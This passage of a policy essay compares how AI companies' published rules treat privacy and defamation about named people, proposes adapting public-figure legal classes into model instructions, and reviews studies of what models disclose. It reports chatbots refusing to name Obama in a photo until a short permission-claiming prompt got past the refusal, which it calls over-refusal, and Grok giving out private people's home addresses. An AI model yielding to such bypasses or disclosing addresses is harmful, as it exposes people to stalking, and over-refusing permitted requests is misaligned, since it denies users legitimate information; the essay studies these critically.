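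The senator's case should be easy, since votes and declared shareholdings are generally public. But the rule also requires that disclosure be unlikely to cause harm, and an accurate answer about the shares could make the senator lose an election. If lost votes count as harm, the rule would block the kind of discussion that *Sullivan* protects. OpenAI can hardly intend this, because elsewhere the Model Spec approves an answer that reports why opponents consider a candidate unqualified. Harm presumably means things like stalking and fraud, but the model has to infer that.

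The pipeline organiser is a harder case. If the model treats her as a public figure, the word "sensitive" is its only reason to discuss her arrests but leave out her divorce, since old newspapers may have reported both. A judge would ask which of the two is germane to the pipeline dispute. If the model treats her as private, it has to decide whether an arrest that led to no conviction is sensitive information, and the rule includes no test for that. The rule also doesn't mention the passage of time, so a model that gives weight to the twelve years since the campaign would have to treat them as part of the context.

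The man in the supermarket has more protection under OpenAI's Model Spec than he would in court, because a fact does not have to be humiliating to count as private under the Spec. A model can treat his workplace as private because angry strangers are looking for him, even if his employer's website lists him.

For that, the model has to know that strangers are looking for him. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation". In its rule on illicit behaviour, OpenAI also tells models never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is reasonable, because a stalker would lie and an honest user would resent the question. But it means that "context" will often be only the wording of the request and whatever the model can tell about where the fact came from.

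OpenAI cites this lack of information as one reason to write specific rules, which make answers to similar requests more consistent. Justice Powell defended broad rules in *Gertz* for much the same reason. For named people, though, OpenAI has written a specific rule about phone numbers but left questions about their conduct almost entirely to judgment.

### Directories, insults and false accusations

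The privacy rule has one exception, for material that the user supplies. A model may translate, summarise, classify or reformat a document that contains private information, as long as it adds nothing from elsewhere. In OpenAI's example, the model should comply when a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with each person's name, class year and phone number. It may not do so if the user gives only the document's web address or title, because it would then be fetching the private information itself.

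OpenAI reasons that reformatting a document the user already has adds very little risk, and that ordinary software could do it anyway. This argument is persuasive for an alumni directory but weaker for a leaked, badly scanned list of protest attendees, which may be almost useless until someone turns it into a table sorted by home address. Like the search results in *Google Spain*, the table could intrude more on people's privacy than the material it came from.

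OpenAI tells the model to assume that the user has the right to share the document, and relies on its terms of use and monitoring to deal with abuse. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), people who break the rules can lose access to its products. That threat may deter some users, but removing access after someone has misused the protest list comes too late to protect the people on it.

A separate, much weaker rule covers insults. Models should not be gratuitously abusive, harassing or negative toward individuals unless the user explicitly asks them to and no other rule forbids it. When a user grumbles about a colleague who types slowly, the model should sympathise without mocking the colleague. But if a user who describes himself as a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted, the model should roast him.

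The example is easy because the professor has consented to the insults. OpenAI does not show what should happen when a user wants a roast of a classmate or a senator. The rule's wording does not distinguish between them, and an explicit request could be enough for either, provided the roast is not hateful toward a protected group or otherwise forbidden. American law is also fairly tolerant of insults, because a joke about someone's hair is not a false statement of fact. A company might still want its model to be gentler with the classmate, who has done nothing to invite ridicule and may see the roast passed around a school.

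AI companies' written rules give less attention to defamatory statements than to phone numbers. In an overview of risks, OpenAI lists inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as an "execution error", alongside a wrong dose of medication. It suggests general remedies, such as avoiding factual mistakes and expressing uncertainty.

Treating defamation as an accuracy problem makes some sense for a model, because it should be accurate about both senators and shopkeepers, even though defamation law demands less care about senators. But some mistakes about people do more damage than others, and some people are less able to repair it. If a model falsely accused the man in the supermarket of a crime, he could lose his job, and he has no press office to deny the accusation. OpenAI's overview doesn't require the model to check such an accusation more carefully than his date of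 birth.

If local law goes beyond OpenAI's own limits and requires a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. This is a good safeguard against secret political censorship, but when the missing information is about a person, it can defeat the purpose of the law. Suppose a European regulator ordered OpenAI to keep the organiser's dropped charges out of answers about her. A user told that the model had omitted information about criminal proceedings would learn most of what the organiser wanted to hide.

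### OpenAI's later revisions

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. Its *Model Release Notes* record an update in December 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for reputations because users often build accusations into their questions. Someone who asks why the organiser went to prison needs to hear that there is no record of it.

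A larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and explains that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The organiser's divorce is one such situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection.

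Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. But OpenAI now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" and less on physical harm when it explains what root rules are meant to prevent. Mowshowitz thinks this change is for the worse, though most of the key elements remain in both versions. For people whom users ask about, it at least confirms that privacy is among the few protections OpenAI will not let its customers override.

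The rewrite also uses the term "contextual integrity", but for a different problem, namely what a model remembers about its own user (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). In OpenAI's example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues. She gave the model the information herself, and what she wanted it for is fairly clear, whereas the organiser told the model nothing, and the facts about her may have passed through a newspaper, a forum and a court file before they reached its training text.

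### Anthropic's weighing of values

Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution, the behaviour specification for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The version published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, on matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but the list does not include exposing a private person. Privacy and freedom from undue surveillance are instead among the values Claude is meant to weigh, along with others such as access to information and creative expression.

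Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, and how much difference Claude's help would make. It also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group.

That exercise works fairly well on the original three questions. Most people who ask where the man in the supermarket works are curious and would lose almost nothing if Claude declined, but a few might turn up at his job. People who ask about the senator's votes have a good deal to gain, and a truthful answer would help a malicious user very little. It also distinguishes the organiser's arrests from her divorce, which few users have a good reason to ask about. Claude can reach these results without deciding which class anyone belongs to.

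The drawback is that the results are hard to predict. Two versions of Claude, or the same version on two occasions, could weigh the organiser's arrests differently, and she would have no rule to cite. The constitution contains no test for public figures, limited or otherwise, and sets no period after which someone becomes private again. It protects against false accusations mainly by requiring honesty in general, which includes expressing no more confidence than the evidence supports.

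Anthropic's usage policy, which binds customers, is more specific. The version that took effect in September 2025 prohibits collecting or accessing private information without permission, including non-public contact details, health data and biometric data. It also prohibits creating misleading information about a person. Like the privacy rule in the Model Spec, the policy protects particular kinds of information, so a senator's medical records get the same protection as a private person's.

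### Other companies

Most other companies address their published rules on named people to customers and rely heavily on existing law. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids violating other people's privacy rights, for example by using personal data without legally required consent. xAI, which develops Grok, forbids violating a person's privacy or right of publicity. Under rules like these, a user who wants to know whether mentioning the organiser's arrests would violate her rights has to consult the law where the organiser lives. Microsoft published a rulebook for its own models in September 2026, as Constantin noted, but it is a draft concerned mainly with keeping models under human control.

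One of Meta's two relevant sets of rules is the acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Unusually, it explicitly prohibits users from generating defamatory content. It also prohibits them from disclosing or inferring private or sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. The ban on inferring matters because a model can sometimes guess a person's health or religion from facts that look harmless.

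Meta's harassment policy for Facebook and Instagram comes much closer to the legal classes. Since 2021 it has had a category between private individuals and public figures, called limited-scope public figures, for people known mainly for activism or journalism and people who became famous involuntarily. The organiser would fit the first description, and an air-traffic controller like Merle Dameron would fit the second. Meta removes some attacks on limited-scope public figures that it would allow against a film star.

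Meta's policy shows that a large company can include classes between public and private in rules it applies to a huge number of posts. A court would treat the organiser as public only on the pipeline, but Meta gives her an intermediate level of protection on every subject. Its test for full public figures also counts followers and news coverage, so someone at the centre of a false rumour could lose protection because of the rumour, an outcome *Hutchinson* was meant to prevent. The policy covers what people post about each other, not what Meta's models tell users.

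| Document | Classes of person | Facts it protects regardless of class | Damaging claims and insults | Can public status be limited to a subject, or fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Public figures, undefined | Private or sensitive information; examples include home addresses, personal phone numbers and card details | Falsehoods are errors to avoid; insults need an explicit request | The privacy rule mentions neither |
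| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | None | No fixed list; privacy is one value to weigh | General duties of honesty and harm avoidance | No rule, though Claude can weigh both |
| Anthropic's usage policy, September 2025 | None | Non-public contact details, health data and biometric data, without permission | Prohibits misleading information about a person | No rule |
| Google's generative AI policy, December 2024 | None | Personal data and biometrics where the law requires consent | Prohibits harassment and bullying | No rule |
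| Meta's Llama 4 policy, 2025 | None | Private or sensitive information, unless the user has a legal right to it | Prohibits defamatory content | No rule |
| Meta's harassment policy, for users' posts | Private individuals, limited-scope public figures and public figures | Not its main subject | Protection from attacks varies by class | Recognises narrow fame, but protection does not vary by subject |

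## Turning the legal classes into instructions a model can follow

Most of these company rules leave a model to judge what it may tell users about a person's conduct. A company could give more guidance by rewriting the defamation classes as steps for the model to follow before it answers. No company seems to have published such instructions for a chatbot. But Facebook has spent years turning similar classes into rules for its moderators, though at least one law professor doubts that AI could apply them.

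### The procedure

The classes need some adapting. Courts use them to decide how much fault a plaintiff must prove when a statement is false, whereas a model would use them mainly to decide which true facts to share. One possible procedure has six steps:

1. Settle who the user means. The model needs a detail that separates the person from others with the same name, such as a town, a job or an event. If the user has not given one, the model can ask.
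2. Check whether the person holds public office or is famous enough to be public on most subjects. Government websites list officials and their responsibilities. Fame is harder to establish, but coverage by many outlets, over several years and on several subjects, is reasonable evidence of it.
3. If the person is neither an official nor that famous, look for a public controversy and the person's part in it. The model has to know what people were arguing about, whom the outcome would affect, and what the person did to influence it. It may find this in news reports or in the person's own speeches and articles.
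4. Decide whether the question is germane to the office or the controversy. The model has to work this out from the wording of the question, since no website will tell it.
5. Check how long ago the events happened and what the person has done since. Dated news reports and court records can help, although someone who has gone back to private life may have left little trace of it.
6. Choose a response: answer fully, answer only within the controversy, withhold the information, or ask for context.

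The model would fully answer a question about a senator's votes. For someone who is a public figure only in connection with one dispute, it would discuss the dispute and leave out the rest of the person's life. It would withhold personal details about a private person, though it could still describe a news event they were caught up in. Asking the user for context can clarify which person or dispute they mean, but it is a poor check on their motives.

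The check for germaneness applies to celebrities too, so that the model does not end up repeating a film star's medical records.

The model should be equally careful about accuracy whichever class a person belongs to. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that the program could recheck any answer that seems to allege misconduct before the user sees it. This precaution would suit people in every class. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors with criminal convictions, it named one who had supposedly faced allegations of plagiarism, then withdrew the claim as soon as he asked for more detail.

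### Three cases

Suppose a user asks whether a senator voted for a bill that would benefit a company in which the senator owns shares. The name and state identify the senator, the Senate's website records the vote, and financial disclosures list the shares. The vote and the shares are relevant to how the senator does the job, and they stay relevant for years because voters may want to judge a whole career. The model should answer fully and cite the records.

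The same user then asks whether the senator has Parkinson's disease. If the senator's office has announced the diagnosis, or if illness has kept the senator away from votes for months, the model should report what is known, because it bears on the senator's ability to serve. If the only evidence is a clip of a trembling hand, the model should say that nobody has confirmed a diagnosis and should not offer its own. If the user asks whether the senator had fertility treatment ten years ago, the model should withhold the answer, even if someone has leaked the records, because it has nothing to do with the job. The senator is a public official in all three situations, so the model cannot decide how to answer from the legal class alone.

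The pipeline organiser holds no office, and few people outside her region know her name. A user asks whether she was arrested during the campaign. Old reports in the regional press describe residents arguing about the pipeline and her speaking at hearings, so she is a public figure on that subject. The model should mention the arrests and add that prosecutors dropped both cases. If the user then asks why her marriage ended, the model should decline, even if it has found the answer. It might answer if she had written in her newspaper column that the campaign ended her marriage, because she would then have made the divorce part of her argument.

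Twelve years later, even working out who the user means becomes risky. Suppose a user types only her name, which several people share. If the model asks whether the user means the pipeline campaigner who now works for a dentist, it reveals her current job. It could avoid this by asking an open question, such as where the user came across the name.

The procedure has a flaw when applied to the man at the back of the supermarket video. The user wants the model to find his name, so the step of identifying him would already be a disclosure. The model can avoid this by working through the other steps using only the description it has. Nothing in the video suggests that he holds office or has joined a public dispute, and his employer has nothing to do with the fight. The model can therefore decline to look for his name or workplace and still tell the user what reporters wrote about the fight.

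So the procedure needs an exception. The model should not identify an unnamed person until it has some reason to think the person is public. This would occasionally protect someone the public has good reason to identify, for example if the bystander were the town's police chief and had watched the fight without stepping in. But in that case, local reporters would probably have named him already.

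### What a judge has and a model lacks

These cases are easy partly because the facts are invented and complete. A judge classifying a real plaintiff gets evidence from both sides, has months to consider it, and rules after publication. A model often has only a single prompt, with no evidence from anyone representing the person, and must classify them before it answers.

A court hears arguments about whether someone is a public figure before it decides, but ChatGPT had none when it produced the false answer that led the radio host Mark Walters to sue OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers began the statement of facts in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) by arguing that Walters was "a Nationally Known Public Figure". The court found that he was a limited-purpose public figure, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, an account of the case by the law firm Haynes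 Boone.

Newspapers also have to decide before they publish, but they can review every sentence first. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* points out that AI developers cannot do this, and warns that those who fear lawsuits may use crude measures that block whole subjects.

Volokh makes a more specific objection in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy). A reporter who writes about an obvious public figure can feel safe from a negligence suit, but an AI system "likely can't reliably tell" whether its output concerns a public figure or a private one. A company that took precautions against negligence might therefore soften its answers about officials as much as those about everyone else. Volokh was discussing whether courts should hold AI companies liable for negligence, which he considered a hard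 call, not how to instruct a model. But if he is right, the procedure would often fail at the step where the model checks for office or fame, and voters could get vague answers about their senators.

Models have improved since Volokh wrote that, and they now seem to have more trouble getting the facts than applying legal tests. Klerman and Spamann had run an experiment in which human judges decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated it with GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. The *Silicon Formalism* researchers had already given GPT-4o a war-crimes case in *Judge AI* (2026) and found it more faithful to precedent than human judges were.

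This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5 received the facts of the dispute and the law pointed to an answer. A user who asks about the organiser doesn't supply such facts, and *Waldbaum* leaves the judge to decide how broadly to define the controversy.

Vague words such as "controversy" and "germane" are themselves a problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of ambiguity a central obstacle to making AI systems follow written rules. It reports early success with giving the model prompts based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes, and with repeatedly rewriting the rules until different readings of them agree more often. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues more generally that law could supply the detail missing from companies' specifications, which often explain a broad principle with only "a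 few pithy scenarios".

Another way to make the words clearer is to give the model decided cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends borrowing from theories of how judges reason by analogy with earlier decisions. OpenAI similarly likens its Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs rulings on particular cases to supplement it. A model given *Firestone* as an example could infer that a few press conferences do not turn a divorce into a public controversy, which is much less obvious from the abstract definition.

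But precedents conflict on who counts as a public figure. Merle Dameron was one under the D.C. Circuit's test and might well have been a private figure under the Fourth Circuit's. Other countries start from different questions. In England and Wales, a claimant has to show serious harm to reputation, which may be difficult when a chatbot made the statement to one person who did not believe it, as Tedone (2026) notes in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*. A model that tried to match the local law would need to know where a lawsuit might take place. A company can avoid most of these problems by choosing one definition for all its users, because it is writing its own rules and not predicting who would win in court. It would still have to obey any stricter local law.

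### Counting mentions

A model could most easily judge how public someone is by how often their name appears. *Facebook v. Sullivan* (Klonick, 2018), which draws on interviews with people who wrote Facebook's early moderation rules, describes a similar test. In 2009, campaigners were pressing the company to do more about bullying, but moderators could not tell from a post which person had power over the other. Facebook decided to remove posts that a private individual reported as bullying and to leave up posts about public figures. Moderators told the two apart by searching for the person on Google News, and counted anyone who came up as public.

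The test was quick, and it let public status fade as a person dropped out of the news. But it worked badly for people who became news against their will. In November 2014, someone tweeted a photograph of a worker bagging items at the American shop chain Target, wearing a name tag that read "Alex". Within days he had gained more than 250,000 followers, appeared on a television talk show and received death threats. A Google News search could not distinguish him from someone who had sought attention. It also missed people who were important only in a small community, so moderators might remove legitimate criticism of them.

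Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2020), a set of slides on revising the rule, shows how difficult it was to define a public figure with numbers. By then, Facebook counted people as public if they had 100,000 followers, or if five news items had mentioned them prominently within two years. The staff noted that nobody had documented a reason for the 100,000 threshold. They proposed raising it to a million and counting only names in headlines, but a crime victim can appear in five headlines in a day. For activists, journalists and the involuntarily famous, they proposed that Facebook's policy staff decide each case individually. A chatbot cannot wait for a policy team to consider every name, so the model would have to judge each case itself.

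Models may confuse fame with public status because of how they learn about people. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that models can be accurate about people who appear often in their training text but may rely on a "best guess" about others. For example, ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley had misappropriated trade secrets, perhaps because he had written articles about them. How often a name appears is therefore useful evidence of whether a model's facts are right, but weak evidence of whether the model should share them. A model may have plenty of accurate information about the victim of a notorious crime, but there may still be good reason to withhold most of it.

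If heavy coverage made that victim public, anyone could strip her of protection by spreading an accusation widely enough. *Hutchinson* prevents publishers from doing this. In *Meet the New Governors, Same as the Old Governors*, a reply to Klonick, Armijo (2018) argues that moderators should follow the same principle. Klonick had suggested abandoning the distinction between voluntary and involuntary public figures because so many people now become famous online by accident.

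Armijo would keep the distinction. His example is the parents of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School, who sued the broadcaster Alex Jones for falsely claiming that they had helped to fake the shooting. He argues that if attention alone made such parents public figures, others might stay silent after a tragedy instead of campaigning for change. He suggests correcting Facebook's search with a simple rule that treats a person as private if the only stories about them concern the bullying they have complained about.

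A model could do something similar by setting aside coverage of the accusation or viral video and considering what is left. The organiser would still have three years of hearings and newspaper columns, while the man in the supermarket would have nothing. This is a much better test than counting headlines, though it works less well when an accusation grows out of an older dispute, because the model then has to decide which stories are about the accusation and which are about the dispute.

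### Why the classes may still be useful

A model can choose a default with less certainty than a court needs to rule on whether someone is a public figure. A court's ruling on Walters's status helps determine whether he can win damages, while a model's first answer is provisional. If the model wrongly treats a county commissioner as private, the user can point to the county's website and ask again. Wrongly treating a private person as public is harder to correct, because nobody can take back a home address once the user has read it.

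Search can supply many of the missing facts, such as what office someone holds and how a prosecution ended. But a search that confirms the organiser's role in the campaign may also reveal her current employer. A careful model would first look for evidence of her public role, and search for the answer to the user's question only if the question was relevant to that role.

The model can also edit its answer instead of refusing. In *Beyond Refusal*, Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which one AI agent flags sensitive inferences, damaging claims and dangerous falsehoods in a draft, and another rewrites them. Across 13 models, the average rate of such content fell from 0.78 to 0.51. The usefulness of the answers, as scored by another AI model, also fell, from 6.04 to 5.45 out of ten.

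Most of that improvement came from the cautious instructions each model received at the start, which reduced the rate to 0.55 without any editing. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to guide a model with a written procedure, but about half the answers still contained something they should not have, even after editing.

The best reason to borrow from defamation law is that it can treat a person as public on some subjects and private on others. A company could keep that idea and drop the labels by telling the model to identify the person's public role and then consider whether the question concerns it. That is enough to separate the organiser's arrests from her divorce without deciding whether she is a limited-purpose public figure. The labels may even do harm, because a model that has classed someone as a "public figure" may treat that person's whole life as open. Brown and colleagues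 similarly warn that privacy "is not a binary variable". Without the labels, court decisions would still be useful as examples of what does and does not belong to a public role.

### What the mistakes would cost

The procedure is most likely to go wrong with limited-purpose public figures, who are public on some subjects but not others. As an invented example, suppose users ask a model 1,000 questions about named people, of which 600 concern famous people, 250 concern limited-purpose public figures and 150 concern private people. The model handles the famous and private people perfectly, but it treats 20% of the limited-purpose public figures as fully public and 30% as private.

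The 20% produce 50 excess disclosures, such as an answer about the organiser's divorce. The 30% produce 75 excess refusals, such as a refusal to discuss her arrests. The model still gets 875 of the 1,000 questions right, so an overall score of 87.5% would conceal that it failed on half of the middle group. (This assumes that every misclassification leads to a wrong answer. In practice some would not, because treating the organiser as fully public does no harm when the user asks only about the pipeline.)

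The company could change what the model does when it is unsure. Suppose that a looser default would lead to 90 excess disclosures and 25 excess refusals, and a stricter one to 25 and 125. If each excess refusal costs one unit, the totals depend on how much worse a disclosure is:

| Default when unsure | Excess disclosures | Excess refusals | Total cost if a disclosure costs 1 | Total cost if a disclosure costs 5 |
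|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90 | 25 | 115 | 475 |
| Original | 50 | 75 | 125 | 325 |
| Stricter | 25 | 125 | 150 | 250 |

The looser default is best if a disclosure is less than 1.25 times as harmful as a refusal, and the stricter one is best if it is more than twice as harmful. Between those values, the company should keep the original default.

The same reasoning works for a single question. Let *p* be the probability that the information ought to stay private, *D* the harm of wrongly disclosing it and *R* the harm of wrongly refusing. The expected harm is *pD* if the model answers and (1 − *p*)*R* if it withholds, so it should withhold when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10% if a wrongful disclosure is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

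The best default depends on how much harm could come from sharing or withholding a particular fact. Giving out a home address can lead to violence, and most users who are refused one lose little, so even slight doubt is a reason to withhold it. But newspapers have already reported the organiser's arrests, and a refusal to discuss them would leave the user with an incomplete account of a public dispute. A company could set a strict default for addresses, health and family life, and a looser one for what people did in a controversy they chose to join.

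In the example, the model makes no mistakes about private people, which is optimistic. If heavy coverage led it to treat 10% of them as public, it could make 15 more excess disclosures. These might do the most damage because those people never sought attention.

Error rates may also vary by language. Before releasing *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open-weight model, its developers tested whether it would defame private people, for example by treating a nonexistent lawsuit as real. It almost always rejected the false claim, except in the one tested language with little training text. It mostly refused to write biographies of private people or added disclaimers, but the results varied widely with the language and the name. The developers released the model anyway because it did better than other commonly used open-weight models.

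## What models disclose, refuse and invent about famous and ordinary people

Researchers have measured which people models recognise, what they disclose about them and what they make up. Most of these studies compare celebrities with ordinary people or with people who do not exist. They rarely include anyone like the pipeline organiser, who is a public figure on only one subject.

### Noticing that a word is a name

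A model can follow a rule about named people only if it notices that a word is somebody's name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as a place, a company or a mineral. Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, looks like Albania. In one example, someone reports finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site and then mentions a culprit. Adomite is a real surname, but popular models took it for a substance.

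The researchers put each ambiguous name into five short passages that could be about either a person or a thing, and asked 12 models to pick out the personal information. GPT-5-mini did best, finding 82% of the ambiguous names on average, compared with 99.6% of 200 popular American first names. GPT-5 found 62% and GPT-4o 57%. Names that resemble minerals were the hardest, and GPT-5 found only 12% of them.

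The test is deliberately hard. When 204 human volunteers classified a sample of names that models often missed, they recognised only 66% as people. GPT-5-mini's score also rose to 93% after the researchers warned it about unusual names and showed it a very similar example. But companies already use models to remove names from medical records and chat logs, and they won't know in advance which names need a warning. Someone called Albanir may therefore get less protection than someone called Williams, for reasons unrelated to how public either person is.

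Online usernames were even harder to find. GPT-5-mini found 37% of Reddit usernames that look like ordinary phrases, compared with 87% of the usernames of the site's most active accounts. This matters for people caught up in online disputes, whom others may know only by a username.

### Knowing who the person is

Models can give far more facts about some people than others, and the differences do not follow the legal classes. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 36 models on 4,685 people, products and other subjects, without web search. Each question gave a name and a brief description, such as the person's job and field. Another model judged the answers, and an answer passed only if it included a specific, correct fact that the description did not reveal. A score of 0.40 means that 40% of the models passed.

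Winners of Nobel prizes and similar awards scored above 0.95 on average, computer science professors 0.55 and a broader group of working researchers 0.40. Gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12, and invented people scored close to zero. Li and Shi concluded that models learn about people mainly through named things they have made, such as a paper or a piece of software. But the thing is often better known than the person who made it. The search company Perplexity, for example, scored 0.89, while its co-founder Johnny Ho scored 0.28. Similarly, a model might know a good deal about the pipeline campaign but very little about the woman who led it, even though she is a limited-purpose public figure.

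Li and Shi also tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, using visits to Wikipedia pages to measure public attention. Recognition of an event depended much more on how high attention peaked than on how long it lasted. This is worrying for people who become public unwillingly, because it suggests that a short burst of intense attention can leave a lasting trace in a model. However, Li and Shi tested recognition of the events, not of the people involved.

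A model's knowledge of someone doesn't seem to fade as their public role does. Among the olympiad winners, the year of the medal made almost no difference, and prizewinners from decades ago still scored near the top. A company that wants its model to follow Justice Blackmun in letting public status lapse will have to write that into the model's instructions.

Recognition would also be an unfair way to decide who is public. Computer science professors in the United States scored 0.64 on average, those in China 0.33 and those in India 0.26. Li and Shi attribute the gap mainly to there being more English text about people who work in America. A model that treated the people it recognised as public could give an Indian official more privacy than an equally powerful American one.

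A company can't rely on a model to report how well it knows someone. When Li and Shi asked models which of two names they knew better, the answers roughly tracked how widely known the names were among all the models, but had almost no relation to what the particular model had shown it knew. A model may therefore be unreliable at deciding when to look someone up before answering.

### Naming people in photographs

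Some companies have trained their models to be much more cautious about faces than about names. In July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 would not name Barack Obama in a photograph from his 2008 presidential campaign. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL named him.

GPT-4.1 and Claude could recognise Obama but refused to name him. They named him, as well as Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, when new instructions told them that they had permission and had to begin their answer with "The people in the image are". So the refusals were a policy, and a few words were enough to get around it. If the policy is meant to protect private people, refusing to name a former president is a clear case of over-refusal.

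None of the six models named a blogger who was not famous, even though his profile picture had been online since 2018. GPT-4.1 still could not name him after the instructions changed. The man at the back of the supermarket would want the same result, but the models may only have failed because they had seen too few labelled pictures of the blogger. They could be more likely to name a man whose face has been in a viral video for months.

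Models that name people can misidentify them. Mistral identified Chan as Sheryl Sandberg, a former executive at Zuckerberg's company who looks nothing like her but has often been photographed with him. These results come from only four pictures, and newer models may behave differently. But a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, made a similar mistake in *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), a study of how well software can disguise people in images. Shown a disguised picture of Leonardo DiCaprio with another person, it identified them as Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson, then gave different names when the researchers asked again. If a model guesses famous names when it cannot see a face clearly, a blurred video of a fight could lead to a false accusation against a celebrity who wasn't there.

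### Home addresses and phone numbers

Contact details should be an easy case, since OpenAI's rules, for example, protect a mayor's personal number as well as a private person's. But chatbots have handled them very differently. In late 2025, reporters at the technology site Futurism gave the free version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address". Business Today (2025) reported that Grok returned ten correct current home addresses and seven old ones. It refused outright only once, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined to give addresses.

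Five months later, in May 2026, the journalist Matt Novak got almost the opposite result when he asked several chatbots for his own contact details. ChatGPT gave him a phone number and an old address, apparently from a records request he had sent to a government agency in 2016. When he asked for another number, it gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak. Grok refused even after he claimed it was a matter of life and death, and Claude objected on privacy grounds.

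Novak tested only one name, and both products had probably changed in the meantime, so neither test provides a lasting ranking. They do show that the wording of a request, or the month it is made, can matter more than who it is about. EPIC, an American privacy group, found that Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all initially refused the question "can you provide me with someone's home address?" That question is easy to refuse because it names nobody, so refusing it is little evidence of what happens when a user supplies a name.

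### What the LMP2 audit found

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what models associate with individuals. Its tool, the Language Model Privacy Probe (LMP2), covers 50 features, from eye colour and native language to employer, illnesses and criminal convictions.

They explain the method with Harry Potter, who lives at Hogwarts. The tool writes up to five versions of a sentence about his residence and cuts off the answer after two letters, as in "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". It then repeats the sentences with 20 random pairs of letters, such as "Po", in place of the correct pair. The model has to complete the last word each time. The tool counts how often each answer comes up and, where the company reveals it, records the probability the model assigned to each one. If one answer dominates, the tool reports high confidence.

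A model might produce the right answer without having learned anything about the person, so the researchers ran the same sentences with "This person" instead of a name and discounted answers that the model would have given about anybody. They also tested 100 invented names. A model can't have learned facts about people who don't exist, so any consistent answers about them must come from the name itself or from the model's general tendencies. Most of the eight models were clearly more confident about 100 famous people than about the invented ones.

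The comparisons help to separate what a model associates with a name from what it would say about anyone, but they cannot show where the association came from. If a model correctly states that someone with a Portuguese surname speaks Portuguese, it may have read this about her or inferred it from the surname. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, acknowledge that nobody can distinguish the two from the answer alone. But some answers are too specific to be inferences. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right at least 83% of the time when they gave famous people's dates of birth, which would be nearly impossible by chance, even with the two digits that the probe gives away.

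The larger models also reproduced famous people's religion, party membership and sexual orientation, and often more than 80% of their answers were correct. A senator's party is the public's business in a way that a film star's sexual orientation usually is not, so a model that treated every fact about a celebrity as public could do real harm with accurate information.

The models were much worse on net worth and the names of stepparents. They also tended to give odd answers, such as confidently describing people as ambidextrous or listing "+1" as a phone number.

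Several of the mistakes the researchers list are barely mistakes. GPT-5 gave the artist Katsushika Hokusai's residence as Japan when the expected answer was Uraga, which is in Japan. It gave the former US national security adviser Susan Rice's degree as a doctorate when the expected answer was "Doctor of Philosophy". Grok-3 gave the German president Frank-Walter Steinmeier's workplace as Schloss Bellevue, the Berlin palace that houses his office, when the expected answer was "Berlin". Grok-3 made a more serious error about the actress and director Ida Lupino, naming her employer as Paramount, where she worked earlier in her career, instead of Warner Bros. Outdated facts like this do little harm to a dead film star, but they could hurt someone who has changed jobs to escape attention.

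### Ordinary people in the same audit

Staufer and Morehouse then let 303 residents of 19 EU countries test what GPT-4o associated with their own names. Each participant chose three features and judged the results. The model's first answer was correct 45% of the time, and the model was at least 60% accurate on 11 of the 50 features. The table shows those 11 and some of the others.

| Feature | Participants who chose it | Correct |
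|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% |
| Country of citizenship | 28 | 62% |
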